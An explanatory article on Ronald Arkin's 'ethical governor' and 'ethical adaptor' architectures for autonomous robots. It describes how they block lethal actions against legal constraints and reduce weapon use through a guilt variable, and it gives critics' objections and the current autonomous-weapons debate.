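# Ethical governors and ethical adaptors: limiting what a robot may do and changing what it does after causing harm

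## What are an ethical governor and an ethical adaptor?

An ethical governor is a part of a robot's control software that checks each proposed action against norms that people wrote beforehand, then allows, changes or blocks it. An ethical adaptor changes the robot's later behavior based on the effects of its past actions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed both with his students between 2006 and 2009 for military robots that might one day fire weapons without a human giving the order each time. Other researchers have since built governors for care, inspection and household robots.

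Suppose a robot in a care home brings residents their painkillers, and one of its norms forbids a second dose within six hours. A resident who was given a tablet at noon asks for another at one o'clock. The behavioural controller, the part of the robot that proposes actions to carry out its task, proposes to fetch the tablet. The governor compares the proposal with the norm, blocks it and notifies a nurse. Because the prohibition is fixed, the governor would also block the proposal if the first tablet had rolled under the bed and the man had never swallowed it.

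Suppose that a week later the robot hands over a tablet that every norm allows, and the resident, drowsy from it, falls and breaks his wrist. The robot broke no norm, so the governor would allow the same action again. The adaptor responds to this kind of case by adding to a stored number when the result is worse than the robot predicted. Once the number is high enough, the robot loses some of its options. For example, it might no longer be allowed to hand over anything sedating unless a nurse is in the room. In Arkin's design, the number never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it, so the robot can only become more cautious until people have reviewed what happened.

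### Where the two parts attach

The governor and the adaptor both require a robot that already works. Arkin's robots have a hybrid architecture, which combines reactive behaviours with deliberative planning. Reactive behaviours, such as stopping when someone steps in front or keeping a set distance from the wall, are quick because they connect sensing to movement almost directly. Deliberative planning is slower and works out routes and the order of tasks. Together they propose a response, which would normally go straight to the actuators (the motors, grippers or weapons through which the robot acts). *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on" component between this architecture and the actuators. When the governor blocks a response, it notifies the planning level so that the robot can look for an alternative,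 and it tells the human operator which norm prevented the action.

Because the governor checks each action last, it can stop a forbidden one whatever went wrong earlier. But it can only use the facts that sensors and databases supply. If a care robot mistakes one resident for another, the governor will check the wrong person's dosing record and may approve a dose it should have blocked.

The name "governor" comes from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, in which weights spun by the engine swing outward as it speeds up, closing the throttle. Arkin and his co-authors borrowed the idea of keeping an engine within bounds set in advance, but made the bounds ethical rather than mechanical. The two governors have a similar purpose but work differently. Watt's gradually corrects a speed the engine has already reached, whereas an ethical governor inspects an action before it happens. The ethical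 adaptor is closer to Watt's governor in that it responds to results, but it does not ease off again when things go well.

### Rules, consequences and moral emotions

A governor's norms are written as constraints, which are statements that a machine can read and test against the situation. In the Robohub interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin explained that a prohibition is something the robot must not do, an obligation is something it must do in given circumstances, and a permission is something it may do. For example, "no second dose within six hours" is a prohibition, and "call for help if the resident does not answer" is an obligation. Arkin's design treats ethical prohibitions as inviolable, so no obligation can outweigh one.

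Deontic logic is the branch of logic for reasoning about statements of this kind. Arkin's group mostly used ordinary predicate logic instead, because the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement already state fairly clearly what they forbid and require. Arkin and colleagues expected health care to need the richer deontic logic. Nobody has written down comparable norms for the home, so war was the easier place to start in this respect.

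The governor and the adaptor are better distinguished by when they work than by the kind of ethics they use. The governor works from a prediction before the robot acts, while the adaptor responds to the result afterward. Moral philosophers commonly separate rule-based ethics (deontology), which judges an act by whether it respects duties and rights, from consequence-based ethics (consequentialism, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form), which judges it by what it brings about. Arkin and his co-authors put both kinds into the governor. It treats the protections in the Geneva Conventions as prohibitions, but it also estimates how much unintended damage a strike would do and weighs that against military necessity, the importance of the target to the mission. The adaptor responds to harm that has already happened and to criticism from human operators, rather than choosing among actions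 by comparing their likely outcomes, as a consequentialist would. It also treats some harm as worse because it exceeds a limit set by a norm.

The number in Arkin's adaptor stands in for guilt, and his group chose guilt from a classification of moral emotions by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, proposed a preliminary definition: moral emotions are those linked to the interests of society, or at least of people other than the one who has the emotion. Two features mark them out. They arise easily even when a person has no stake in the event, as when a photograph of a suffering child stirs sympathy, and they push people towards acts that help others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so Haidt draws no sharp line around the moral emotions. He sorts the main ones into four families:

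- other-condemning: contempt, anger and disgust
- self-conscious: shame, embarrassment and guilt
- other-suffering: compassion
- other-praising: gratitude and elevation (the uplift people feel on seeing someone behave well)

Guilt suited the engineers because it concerns a particular act rather than the whole agent, as shame does, and so leaves room to do better. This is roughly what one wants from a correction signal. The psychologists Smits and De Boeck had also already published a mathematical model of guilt that included a threshold, while models of compassion were scarce. Arkin and his co-authors concede that some people will see a battlefield robot's lack of compassion as a serious deficit. They answer that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, towards civilians and the wounded for instance, so a robot that obeys those laws behaves compassionately. This seems right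 where the law requires compassion, but it does not help where the law permits a killing that a compassionate soldier would have found a way to avoid.

The 2012 paper states that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable, not to anything the robot experiences. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin discusses the worry that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines and lose touch with reality. That worry applies to robots that display emotion to their users, but much less to a hidden number that disables a weapon or locks a medicine drawer.

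### The Army project

Arkin traces his interest in the subject to a 2004 symposium on robot ethics, where he heard about the Geneva Conventions and the Vatican's position. Robots were then moving from the laboratory into the real world. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the project had been hard to sell. The grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he suggested this might reflect the department's level of interest. He planned to survey opinion in the first year, work on the design in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

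Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), gives the results of the survey, which asked soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and members of the public about robots that kill. It found that 56% of respondents considered it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 69% believed that robots would make wars easier to start. Two thirds wanted the robot held to higher ethical standards than a soldier. 59% thought it should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which comes close to endorsing a governor.

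Fewer participants thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot (49%) than sympathy (59%), and 75% opposed anger, although Haidt places anger among the most typical moral emotions. All these figures should be treated with some caution because the survey ran online, only 11% of the participants were women, and the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots.

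Arkin set out the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007. He called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in its summary, part of which the security writer Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* came out in May 2009, according to Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009).

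The full architecture has four components, and the governor and adaptor are two of them. They are easiest to place by when they act:

- The responsibility advisor works before a mission, telling the human operators what they are taking responsibility for, and it also handles their overrides.
- Ethical behavioural control works inside the individual reactive behaviours, giving each one its own constraints so that it tends not to propose a forbidden action in the first place.
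- The governor checks whatever the behaviours propose, at the end of the chain.
- The adaptor comes in once the robot has acted and the damage is known.

In the care home, ethical behavioural control would mean writing the medicine-fetching behaviour so that the robot never heads for the cabinet before six hours have passed. If that worked every time, the governor would have nothing to block, but Arkin's design keeps both. His final report describes prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor but lists none for ethical behavioural control, so the demonstrations relied on the governor's final check.

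In their 2012 paper, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner gave definitions of the two components that no longer mention war. The governor restricts a robot's behaviour to "predefined social norms", and the adaptor uses the moral emotions to modify behaviour in light of its consequences. They believed both components would generalise to homes and health care. This was still a conjecture, since the implementations they reported were military, and they described the application of machine ethics to real robots as still in its infancy.

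### Simulation and adoption

Those military prototypes ran in MissionLab, the Georgia Tech laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The governor vetted attacks by a simulated unmanned aircraft, and the adaptor took weapons away from a simulated rotorcraft. The designers chose the numbers in the adaptor's scenario arbitrarily and said they wanted only a proof of concept. A simulation can show that the software does what the design prescribes, but not that a real robot's sensors would supply the facts that the norms refer to. Arkin and his co-authors assumed that a robot could tell legitimate targets from everyone else with known accuracy, and acknowledged that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

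Arkin told Robohub in 2017 that the system "was not intended to be fielded", though he hoped others might use its core ideas. He also said the project had ended around 2010. When Communications of the ACM asked whether the Defense Department meant to use the architecture, he replied that researchers hand in their work and get little or no feedback. A limited search of the news up to November 2026 found no report of any armed force or company adopting either component. This is weak evidence, because armies and manufacturers rarely publish their control software, and a product could well contain a similar gate under another name.

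The debate over autonomous weapons has become urgent, but it has largely left out the ethical governor. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, at least 50 countries were calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel had indicated that they would oppose such rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Accounts differ on whether weapons that pick their own targets are already in use. WGCU describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. An opinion piece, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), cites New York Times reporting that a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three civilians, after its onboard system had reportedly selected the target. Arkin proposed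 building the law into the weapon. According to The Economist, as cited in The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'*, experts think it possible to encode the Geneva Conventions into AI weapons, but such proposals are "not on the table".

The Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons cannot fully comply with the Conventions. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, told WGCU that these weapons may be unable to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Arkin's governor has a prohibition that protects surrendering soldiers, but it takes effect only if the robot has already recognised the surrender.

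## How does the governor decide whether an action may go ahead?

Arkin's governor allows a strike only if it passes four tests. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty, the strike must not violate any prohibition, at least one obligation must require force, and there must be a way to strike that keeps the expected damage within a limit. In 2009, Arkin built a working version with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan for a simulated unmanned aircraft.

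### A funeral in a cemetery

The aircraft flies a fixed route over an area with two "kill zones", where its orders allow it to attack. In one of them, it comes across a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, a scene that Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event. The behavioural controller proposes an attack, because the designers set it to do so for every enemy it identified so that the governor would have proposals to evaluate.

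The proposal goes first to the evidence generator, which turns sensor readings, the map and the mission's settings into short statements about the situation. For the funeral, these include "target within kill zone", "target is a muster" (a gathering of soldiers), "target in proximity of a cultural landmark" and "target is discriminated" (the robot has identified it as an enemy). The generator writes the statements on a "blackboard", a store that the rest of the governor reads. It produces a new set for each proposal, so the verdict can change if the target moves.

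The condition "target is discriminated" depends on how certain the robot is of what it has recognised. The robot's perception system is meant to assign a certainty to each thing it recognises, for example 0.9 for "combatant", and people set a minimum for each category before the mission. The robot may not attack a target below the minimum, regardless of the constraints, but it could manoeuvre for a better look.

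Next, a component called the constraint marshaller fetches every constraint that is switched on. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and the design requires a special "two-key" permission to alter them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire on a particular mission. Each constraint has seven fields, shown here with the constraint that matters in the cemetery:

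| Field | What it holds | In the cemetery constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the norm comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether it applies on this mission | Active |
| Short description | A label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The wording of the legal rule | The ban on attacking cultural property |
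| Classification | A class, used to put constraints in order | Missing from the published example |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The origin and the two descriptions are included so that an operator can see afterwards why the governor stopped the attack. The governor does not use them to decide whether to stop it.

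The constraint interpreter, a small logic program, then compares the logical form with the blackboard. The robot has identified the soldiers, and the designers counted a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so both halves are true and the prohibition applies. The interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gate between the behavioural controller and the actuators, and the aircraft continues along its route.

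Because this constraint protects the cemetery rather than the people in it, it would not have applied if the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field. The safety of any civilians among the mourners would then have depended on the governor's estimate of the damage.

Arkin and colleagues also state formally what the governor has to achieve. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let P_l-unethical be the set of lethal responses that are unethical. Every response ρ that reaches the actuators must then satisfy

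ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

The governor enforces this by mapping an unethical ρ to the null response, ø, which means that the robot does not fire. In the 2012 account, it may instead substitute an acceptable alternative. The constraints, rather than the formula, determine which responses are unethical, so the guarantee depends on how good the constraints are.

### Why the default is to hold back

The governor considers an attack only while three background conditions hold: the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is some military necessity, and a person has accepted responsibility. It then applies its tests in a fixed order, which one can write as a single condition:

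fire only if D ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ Q

Here D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The f's are the active prohibitions and the o's are the active obligations, each true or false in the present situation. Q means that there is a proportionate way to strike.

A single true prohibition stops the attack, even if an obligation is also true. The robot also holds fire if no prohibition or obligation applies. A human soldier in that position, permitted by law to shoot an enemy but not ordered to, could choose whether to fire. The governor always blocks the attack because it has no category for force that is permitted but not required.

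The prototype can use such simple logic because holding fire satisfies every prohibition at once, so two prohibitions can never conflict. If a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, the prohibition takes precedence because the interpreter checks it first. When a prohibition applies because a known enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. In other cases, it reports the problem and replans.

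The governor holds back by default when it lacks a reason to fire, so leaving out an obligation makes the robot too cautious. But if the programmers leave out a prohibition, an attack it would have stopped can go ahead. A missing fact probably has the same effect. If the cemetery is not on the map, the evidence generator would have no basis for writing "in proximity of a cultural landmark" on the blackboard. The interpreter would then presumably treat the condition as false and detect no violation.

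### How much damage is acceptable?

An attack that passes the first three tests goes to the collateral damage estimator, which looks for an acceptable way of carrying it out. The designers followed the political philosopher Michael Walzer here. An older principle, double effect, excuses the death of innocents if nobody intended it and it is not out of proportion to the military gain. Walzer's principle of double intention asks for more, because the attacker must also actively try to reduce civilian deaths. The estimator does this by searching:

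1. It starts with the weapon that is most effective against the target.
2. It considers each release position from which that weapon would disable the target, and discards any position that would break a prohibition.
3. For each remaining position it estimates the harm, adding up damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy forces and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the least harm.
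4. If that harm is within the limit for this target, the search ends and the attack may go ahead. Otherwise the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and starts again. If it runs out of weapons, the governor blocks the attack.

The limit depends on the target's military necessity, which people rate from 1 to 5:

| Military necessity | Most unintended damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
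| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The designers described these values as purely hypothetical. Because "high" is the top category of damage, the table sets no limit for a target rated 5, and only the prohibitions restrain the robot.

The search also does somewhat less than Walzer's principle seems to require. It stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable position, without checking whether a less effective weapon that might also disable the target would harm fewer people. Comparing all the weapons before choosing would be closer to the principle and easy to program.

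In the second scenario, which uses the search, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The robot has identified the convoy, no prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and one obligation applies, which is to engage enemy convoys. The designers rated the military necessity at 2, so only low damage is acceptable.

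Some release positions would damage the hospital, so the prohibition on attacking hospitals rules them out. Others would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than a target of this importance justifies. The estimator finds a position that spares both buildings. But every position leaves some danger to civilians, and the chosen one may kill the people in the taxi. The governor still permits the strike, so "low" damage in the table can include a civilian death.

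The hospital and the apartment building both survive, but the hospital is much better protected because its prohibition holds at every level of military necessity. The apartment building is protected only by the table, so its safety depends heavily on the military necessity rating that a person enters beforehand. If the convoy had been rated 5, the table would have allowed the building's destruction, although the search would still have favored a position that avoided it.

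Both scenarios are demonstrations in cases that the designers chose. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan reported no error rates and did not compare the governed aircraft with an ungoverned one. An informative comparison would have needed a different controller, since one that proposes to attack every enemy would make almost any governor look good. After the strike, the adaptor compares the damage estimate with what actually happened.

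### Can a robot tell a combatant from a civilian?

In both scenarios, the robot correctly identifies the enemy before the governor does anything. Arkin's group assumed the robot could do this and did not build the perception system it would need.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, regards this assumption as the central weakness. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) called the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has developed yet. On its own, it cannot distinguish "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He also says it has no inference engine, which overstates the case because the constraint interpreter is a simple one. He is right about perception, however, and Arkin and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

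Sharkey also objects to the term "ethical governor" as a "wishful mnemonic", a phrase he borrows from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which described what they hoped the program would do. He suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. This test works even better on the constraints. If we rename TargetDiscriminated as G0034, the cemetery rule only requires the robot to hold fire when G0034 and some other condition are true. A perception system would have to connect G0034 to real soldiers, and the simulation did not need one.

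Sharkey had two doubts about that system, the first about its sensors. A robot could use cameras, lasers and infrared to detect that something was human, he wrote, but not much more. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, can check whether the radar is friendly but not whether it is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. He also doubted that the system would have the common sense and battlefield awareness it would need even with good sensors. He expected limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but suspected that human-level discrimination might never be computationally feasible.

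The doubt about sensors has probably held up less well than the doubt about common sense. Machine vision has improved a great deal since 2012, and recognising a uniform or a rifle is now much easier. The doubt about common sense depends less on image quality. *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a frightened civilian and a threatening combatant, who may look much the same. To tell them apart, a soldier has to understand what the person intends, which Human Rights Watch, which published the report, said a robot could not do.

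Recognition would also have to be very accurate where fighters are rare. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 adults in a town are fighters, and that a robot classifies 95% of people correctly in both groups. It would label about 48 of the fighters and about 48 of the 950 civilians as combatants, so half the people it treated as legitimate targets would be civilians. The certainty figure therefore has to reflect how common combatants are in the area, as well as how good the classifier is. The governor compares the figure with a minimum but cannot check whether the figure is correct.

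Arkin replies that robots will eventually do this better than people. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), which he wrote with Marchant, Allenby and others, lists his reasons. Robots will have a wider range of sensors than soldiers, and they can combine information from many sources much faster. They need not feel fear or anger. They can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. The article describes this as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes' downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots also have no need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when unsure.

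Only the sensors and the combining of information would clearly help a robot to tell people apart. These are predictions, which the article makes "despite the current state of the art". The point about self-protection seems stronger, because it does not require a robot to see better than a soldier. A soldier who waits to make sure may be killed, whereas an army can risk losing a robot that waits. But this helps only if the army accepts those losses and sets the minimum certainty high, and if the certainty figure is low when the robot is likely to be wrong.

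Surrender is a good test case, since people do surrender to aircraft with nobody on board. Marchant and colleagues recount that in the 1991 Gulf War several Iraqis on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed Pioneer drone, which they associated with shelling from an American battleship. Humans operated the Pioneer remotely and could interpret the flags, but an autonomous aircraft would have to recognise them by itself.

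### Can anyone write the laws of war as constraints?

Even with perfect sensors, someone would have to translate the law into conditions that software can test. Arkin and colleagues thought the laws of war and the rules of engagement were clear enough for this. Their critics disagree, for several reasons.

One problem is that the law does not define its terms precisely enough for a computer to apply them. Sharkey argues that a computer can carry out any procedure that people can write down in full, but that nobody has a usable definition of a civilian. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The prototype avoids the problem by assuming that the robot's perception system can classify people as "combatant" or "noncombatant". Engineers could perhaps train a classifier on examples instead of writing a definition,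 but the people labeling the examples would disagree about the same borderline cases, such as a farmer who sometimes carries ammunition.

Sharkey and Suchman (2013), in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, extend the objection to the rules of engagement. They draw on Peter Asaro's point that these rules reflect politics, public relations and military strategy as well as law, and that soldiers on the ground often find them vague. The governor's obligations come entirely from these rules. Writing a vague obligation broadly is more dangerous than writing a vague prohibition broadly, because it widens the circumstances in which the robot may fire, while a broad prohibition makes the robot miss some opportunities.

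Sharkey divides proportionality into an "easy" problem, choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the damage, and a "hard" one, deciding whether to use force at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, known as "bugsplat". In his example, such software might reduce the number of children killed at a school near the target from 200 to 50, but someone would still have to decide whether the strike justified killing 50 children. He thinks an accountable commander who knows the circumstances has to make this judgement.

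The estimator's search is part of the easy problem. People answer the hard one in advance, when they fill in the table and rate the target, before anyone knows about this particular convoy or the taxi parked beside it. A defender of the governor could say that this is what Sharkey wants, since humans decide how many civilian lives a target is worth. But a commander looking at the scene might decide that an attack on a low-priority convoy could wait ten minutes for the taxi to leave. Under the published algorithm, the robot fires because it has an obligation to engage convoys and the expected damage is acceptable.

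Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who worked as a software developer for more than a decade, objects that the rules a governor is meant to follow can contradict each other. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, concluded that existing attempts to give robots morality by algorithm are misleading and dangerous. When Reisener and Lehr (2012) interviewed him about the governor for *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he took an example from the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, but another makes an enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory a legitimate target. Matthias reads the second rule as including civil airliners, and therefore argues that the two rules conflict and cannot guide a machine.

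The governor handles this case better than he suggests. It checks prohibitions first, so the rule against attacking civilian objects would protect the airliner, provided the robot had recognised it as one. But the second rule is still vague. Whoever wrote it probably meant military aircraft and trusted pilots to understand that. A programmer cannot rely on that understanding and has to decide what the rule means before writing it down. Every vague phrase in the rules requires such a decision, which the programmer may have no legal authority to make.

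Matthias's best point is probably about who controls the rules. The owner of a steam engine wants Watt's governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. A military force, however, will sometimes want to carry out a strike that an ethical governor would block. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* describes this as a clash of interests that did not arise with the original governor. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that an impartial morality would occasionally favour the enemy, so an army has a motive to install an interpretation that favours itself. He also asked who would ever read the code. He wanted independent outsiders to build such modules and the public to be able to inspect them.

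Arkin's design partly addresses this. The two-key permission makes it harder to tamper with the laws of war, and a person has to accept responsibility before the robot can fire. But the force that wants to win sets the minimum certainty, the rating of each target and the rules of engagement. None of these requires two-key permission, so a commander could make the robot much more permissive without changing any of the laws of war.

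The same article criticises the governor for treating ethics as a negative feedback loop that corrects deviations from a reference action, but that description fits Watt's governor better than Arkin's.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses thought experiments, mathematical logic and theoretical computer science to look for fundamental limits on the moral behaviour of intelligent machines. Better sensors would not remove such limits. However, the limits do not affect the governor's own check, which always finishes because it compares a finite list of simple formulas with a finite list of statements. If they matter in practice, they are more likely to affect the earlier step of working out what is true of the situation and what would follow from a strike.

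Arkin's general answer to the critics is that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who are not perfect either. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he called a ban premature and argued that machines might follow humanitarian law more consistently than people do in the confusion of combat. *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, an IEEE Spectrum guest post drawn from the same essay, goes further and suggests that there may be a moral imperative to use such weapons if they can reduce casualties. But a summary of the essay published in 2014 says it "remains to be seen" how far robots can match soldiers in obeying the law.

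Matthias rejects the comparison. He told his interviewers that every shop has some shoplifters, yet nobody concludes that only machines should do the shopping. Sharkey would rather spend the money on finding out when soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on better training and monitoring. The shoplifting analogy is not very persuasive, because the stakes are much lower and a shop can survive some theft. If robots killed far fewer civilians, it would be hard to justify sending soldiers instead. Whether they would is an empirical question that the 2009 prototype cannot help to answer.

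One of Matthias's arguments would hold even if the answer were favourable. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders that their rules allow. He mentions those who disobeyed under the Third Reich and those who would not shoot at their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. A governor blocks forbidden actions more reliably than most people would refuse them, but only if somebody has already written them down as forbidden. A regime that wrote the constraints itself could leave out the one that protected the demonstrators.

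## How does the adaptor turn harm into a change of behaviour?

The governor permits a strike based on a damage estimate, which can be wrong. When the damage is worse than predicted, the adaptor adds to a running total called the guilt variable. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons. Arkin and Ulam, who published the prototype in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), had to decide when guilt should accrue, how much each event should add and how the total should affect the robot's behaviour.

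### When does guilt accrue?

The robot's guilt total goes up if an operator, or anyone else on its own side, tells it that it performed badly. The design gives civilians who live in the kill zone no way to do this.

It can also come from the robot's assessment of its own strike, which starts automatically each time it fires on a target. The robot combines its sensor data with reports from ground commanders and any other intelligence to work out what the strike did. In the design that Arkin and colleagues describe, it looks at three kinds of damage: civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property. For each kind i, guilt accrues if

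d_i − d̂_i > t_i

Here d_i is the damage the robot observes, d̂_i is the damage the governor's estimator predicted before the strike, and t_i is a tolerance. If the tolerance for civilian casualties is zero, one more casualty than predicted exceeds it.

This test detects only unexpected harm, which is a narrower category than unintended harm. Arkin and colleagues write that guilt should result only from "unintentional effects". But under the principle of double effect, the deaths of the people in the taxi beside the convoy would be unintended even if the robot had predicted them. The adaptor would add no guilt for those deaths because the observed damage would match the estimate, whereas a soldier who fired in the same circumstances might feel guilty for years.

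Counting only unexpected deaths makes sense as engineering, because they suggest that something is wrong with the robot's predictions. Expected deaths follow from the limits people set in the governor, and taking away the robot's bombs would not correct those limits. But since expected deaths don't add to the guilt total, a low total is not evidence that the robot has harmed few people.

### How much guilt does a strike add?

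The amount comes from a formula that two psychologists at the Catholic University of Leuven, Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, used to study guilt in teenagers. Smits (2003) reports the study in *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*. Forty-six students aged 17 to 19 described occasions on which they had felt guilty. The psychologists chose ten of these stories, including ones about passing on a friend's secret, copying someone's homework, and leaving a brass band after learning the trumpet there for free. They gave the stories to 270 students, of whom 268 replied. For each story, the students said whether they would feel guilty, whether they would feel they had violated a norm, whether they would worry about what they had done, and whether they would want to make amends.

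The model gives the probability P that a particular person feels guilty in a particular situation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(β − θ)

β is the power of the situation to make people feel guilty, and θ is the person's threshold, which is low in people who feel guilty easily. The weight a determines how sharply the probability changes with the gap between the two. When β equals θ, the probability is one half. For a student with a threshold of 0, the published values give a probability of about 90% for passing on the secret and about 10% for leaving the band.

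β is itself a weighted sum:

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + … + τ

Each β_k is the situation's power to produce one component of guilt, each σ_k is the weight of that component, and τ is a constant. Smits and De Boeck used the students' answers to estimate weights of 0.245 for norm violation, 0.591 for worrying and 0.300 for wanting to make amends, and a τ of −0.082.

Arkin and Ulam kept the right-hand side of the first equation but replaced the probability with an amount:

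Guilt = a(β − θ)

They also gave most of the symbols a new meaning:

| Symbol | In the psychological model | In the adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| β | How strongly the situation induces guilt | The weighted harm of one strike, plus operator input |
| β₁, β₂, … | Norm violation, worrying, wanting to make amends | Four kinds of harm |
| σ₁, σ₂, … | Weights estimated from the students' answers | Weights chosen by the designers, from 0 to infinity |
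| τ | A constant that fixes the scale | Input from the operator |
| θ | A person's guilt threshold | A threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission |
| a | How sharply the answers depend on β − θ | A factor from 0 to 1, lower for more important missions |

The four kinds of harm are:

- the number of friendly casualties
- the number of civilian casualties
- civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows
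- damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allows

The adaptor therefore uses the psychologists' algebra but hardly any of their findings. Worrying was by far the most important component of the students' guilt, but the robot has nothing that corresponds to worrying or to making amends. Smits and De Boeck made no strong claims about guilt in general, because they had used only ten situations and a narrow range of ages. Their evidence cannot show that the robot's weights are right, because those weights measure something else.

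Replacing a probability with an amount also creates a small technical problem. In the original model, β − θ can be negative, which means the person will probably not feel guilty. In the adaptor, a negative value would reduce the running total, which is never supposed to fall, so the program presumably has to treat any harm below the threshold as adding zero.

### What does the robot lose?

The adaptor divides the robot's weapons into classes of similar destructive power and gives each class its own guilt threshold. The more destructive the class, the lower the threshold. When the total passes a threshold, the adaptor disables every weapon in that class for the rest of the mission. Above a maximum that the designer or commander sets, the robot loses all its weapons:

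if V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ø

V_guilt is the running total, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal responses open to the robot. That set is now empty. The robot may stay in the area and continue reconnaissance or surveillance. It gets its weapons back only after people have reviewed the mission, or if operators override the restriction and accept responsibility. Communications of the ACM reported that when the robot refuses to fire, two people have to sign off before it may fire.

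In the demonstration, an unmanned rotorcraft patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The maximum guilt is 100, and the designers gave the four kinds of harm these weights:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

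The rotorcraft drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit in the first kill zone, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the strike killed two civilians, and the robot itself detects a badly damaged building nearby. The adaptor treats each of these as an underestimate of one step, from no damage to low damage. The mission has medium military necessity, so a is 0.75:

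Guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

(The published sum also has a term of 0 × ∞ for friendly casualties, which the program has to count as zero.)

This is enough to disable the guided bombs. In the second kill zone, the rotorcraft has to use its missiles, and it underestimates the civilian casualties again. The total reaches the maximum, so the adaptor disables everything. The second strike must have added at least 42.25 to the total. If it caused no excess damage to buildings and the casualties were again one step worse than predicted, at least seven civilians must have been killed or injured, since 0.75 × (7 + 50) = 42.75.

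In the demonstration, the mechanism worked as designed, but the first restriction did not prevent the second mistake. Smaller weapons limit the harm a bad estimate can do, but they do not make the next estimate more accurate. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after the mission that could add prohibitions based on what caused the guilt, but they had not implemented it. They argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unforeseen harm is better than one that cannot. That seems right as long as the robot's own side can manage without those weapons.

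### How much depends on the numbers?

Since the designers chose the weights arbitrarily, it is worth changing them to see which parts of the design matter most.

The calculation leaves out θ and τ, which is the same as setting both to zero, so the robot has no allowance for small errors and nobody has criticised it. With a θ of 20, the same strike would add 42.75 instead of 57.75. The result also depends on what harm is discovered. If the ground forces had not found the two bodies, the robot would have known only about the building, and the strike would have added 18.75.

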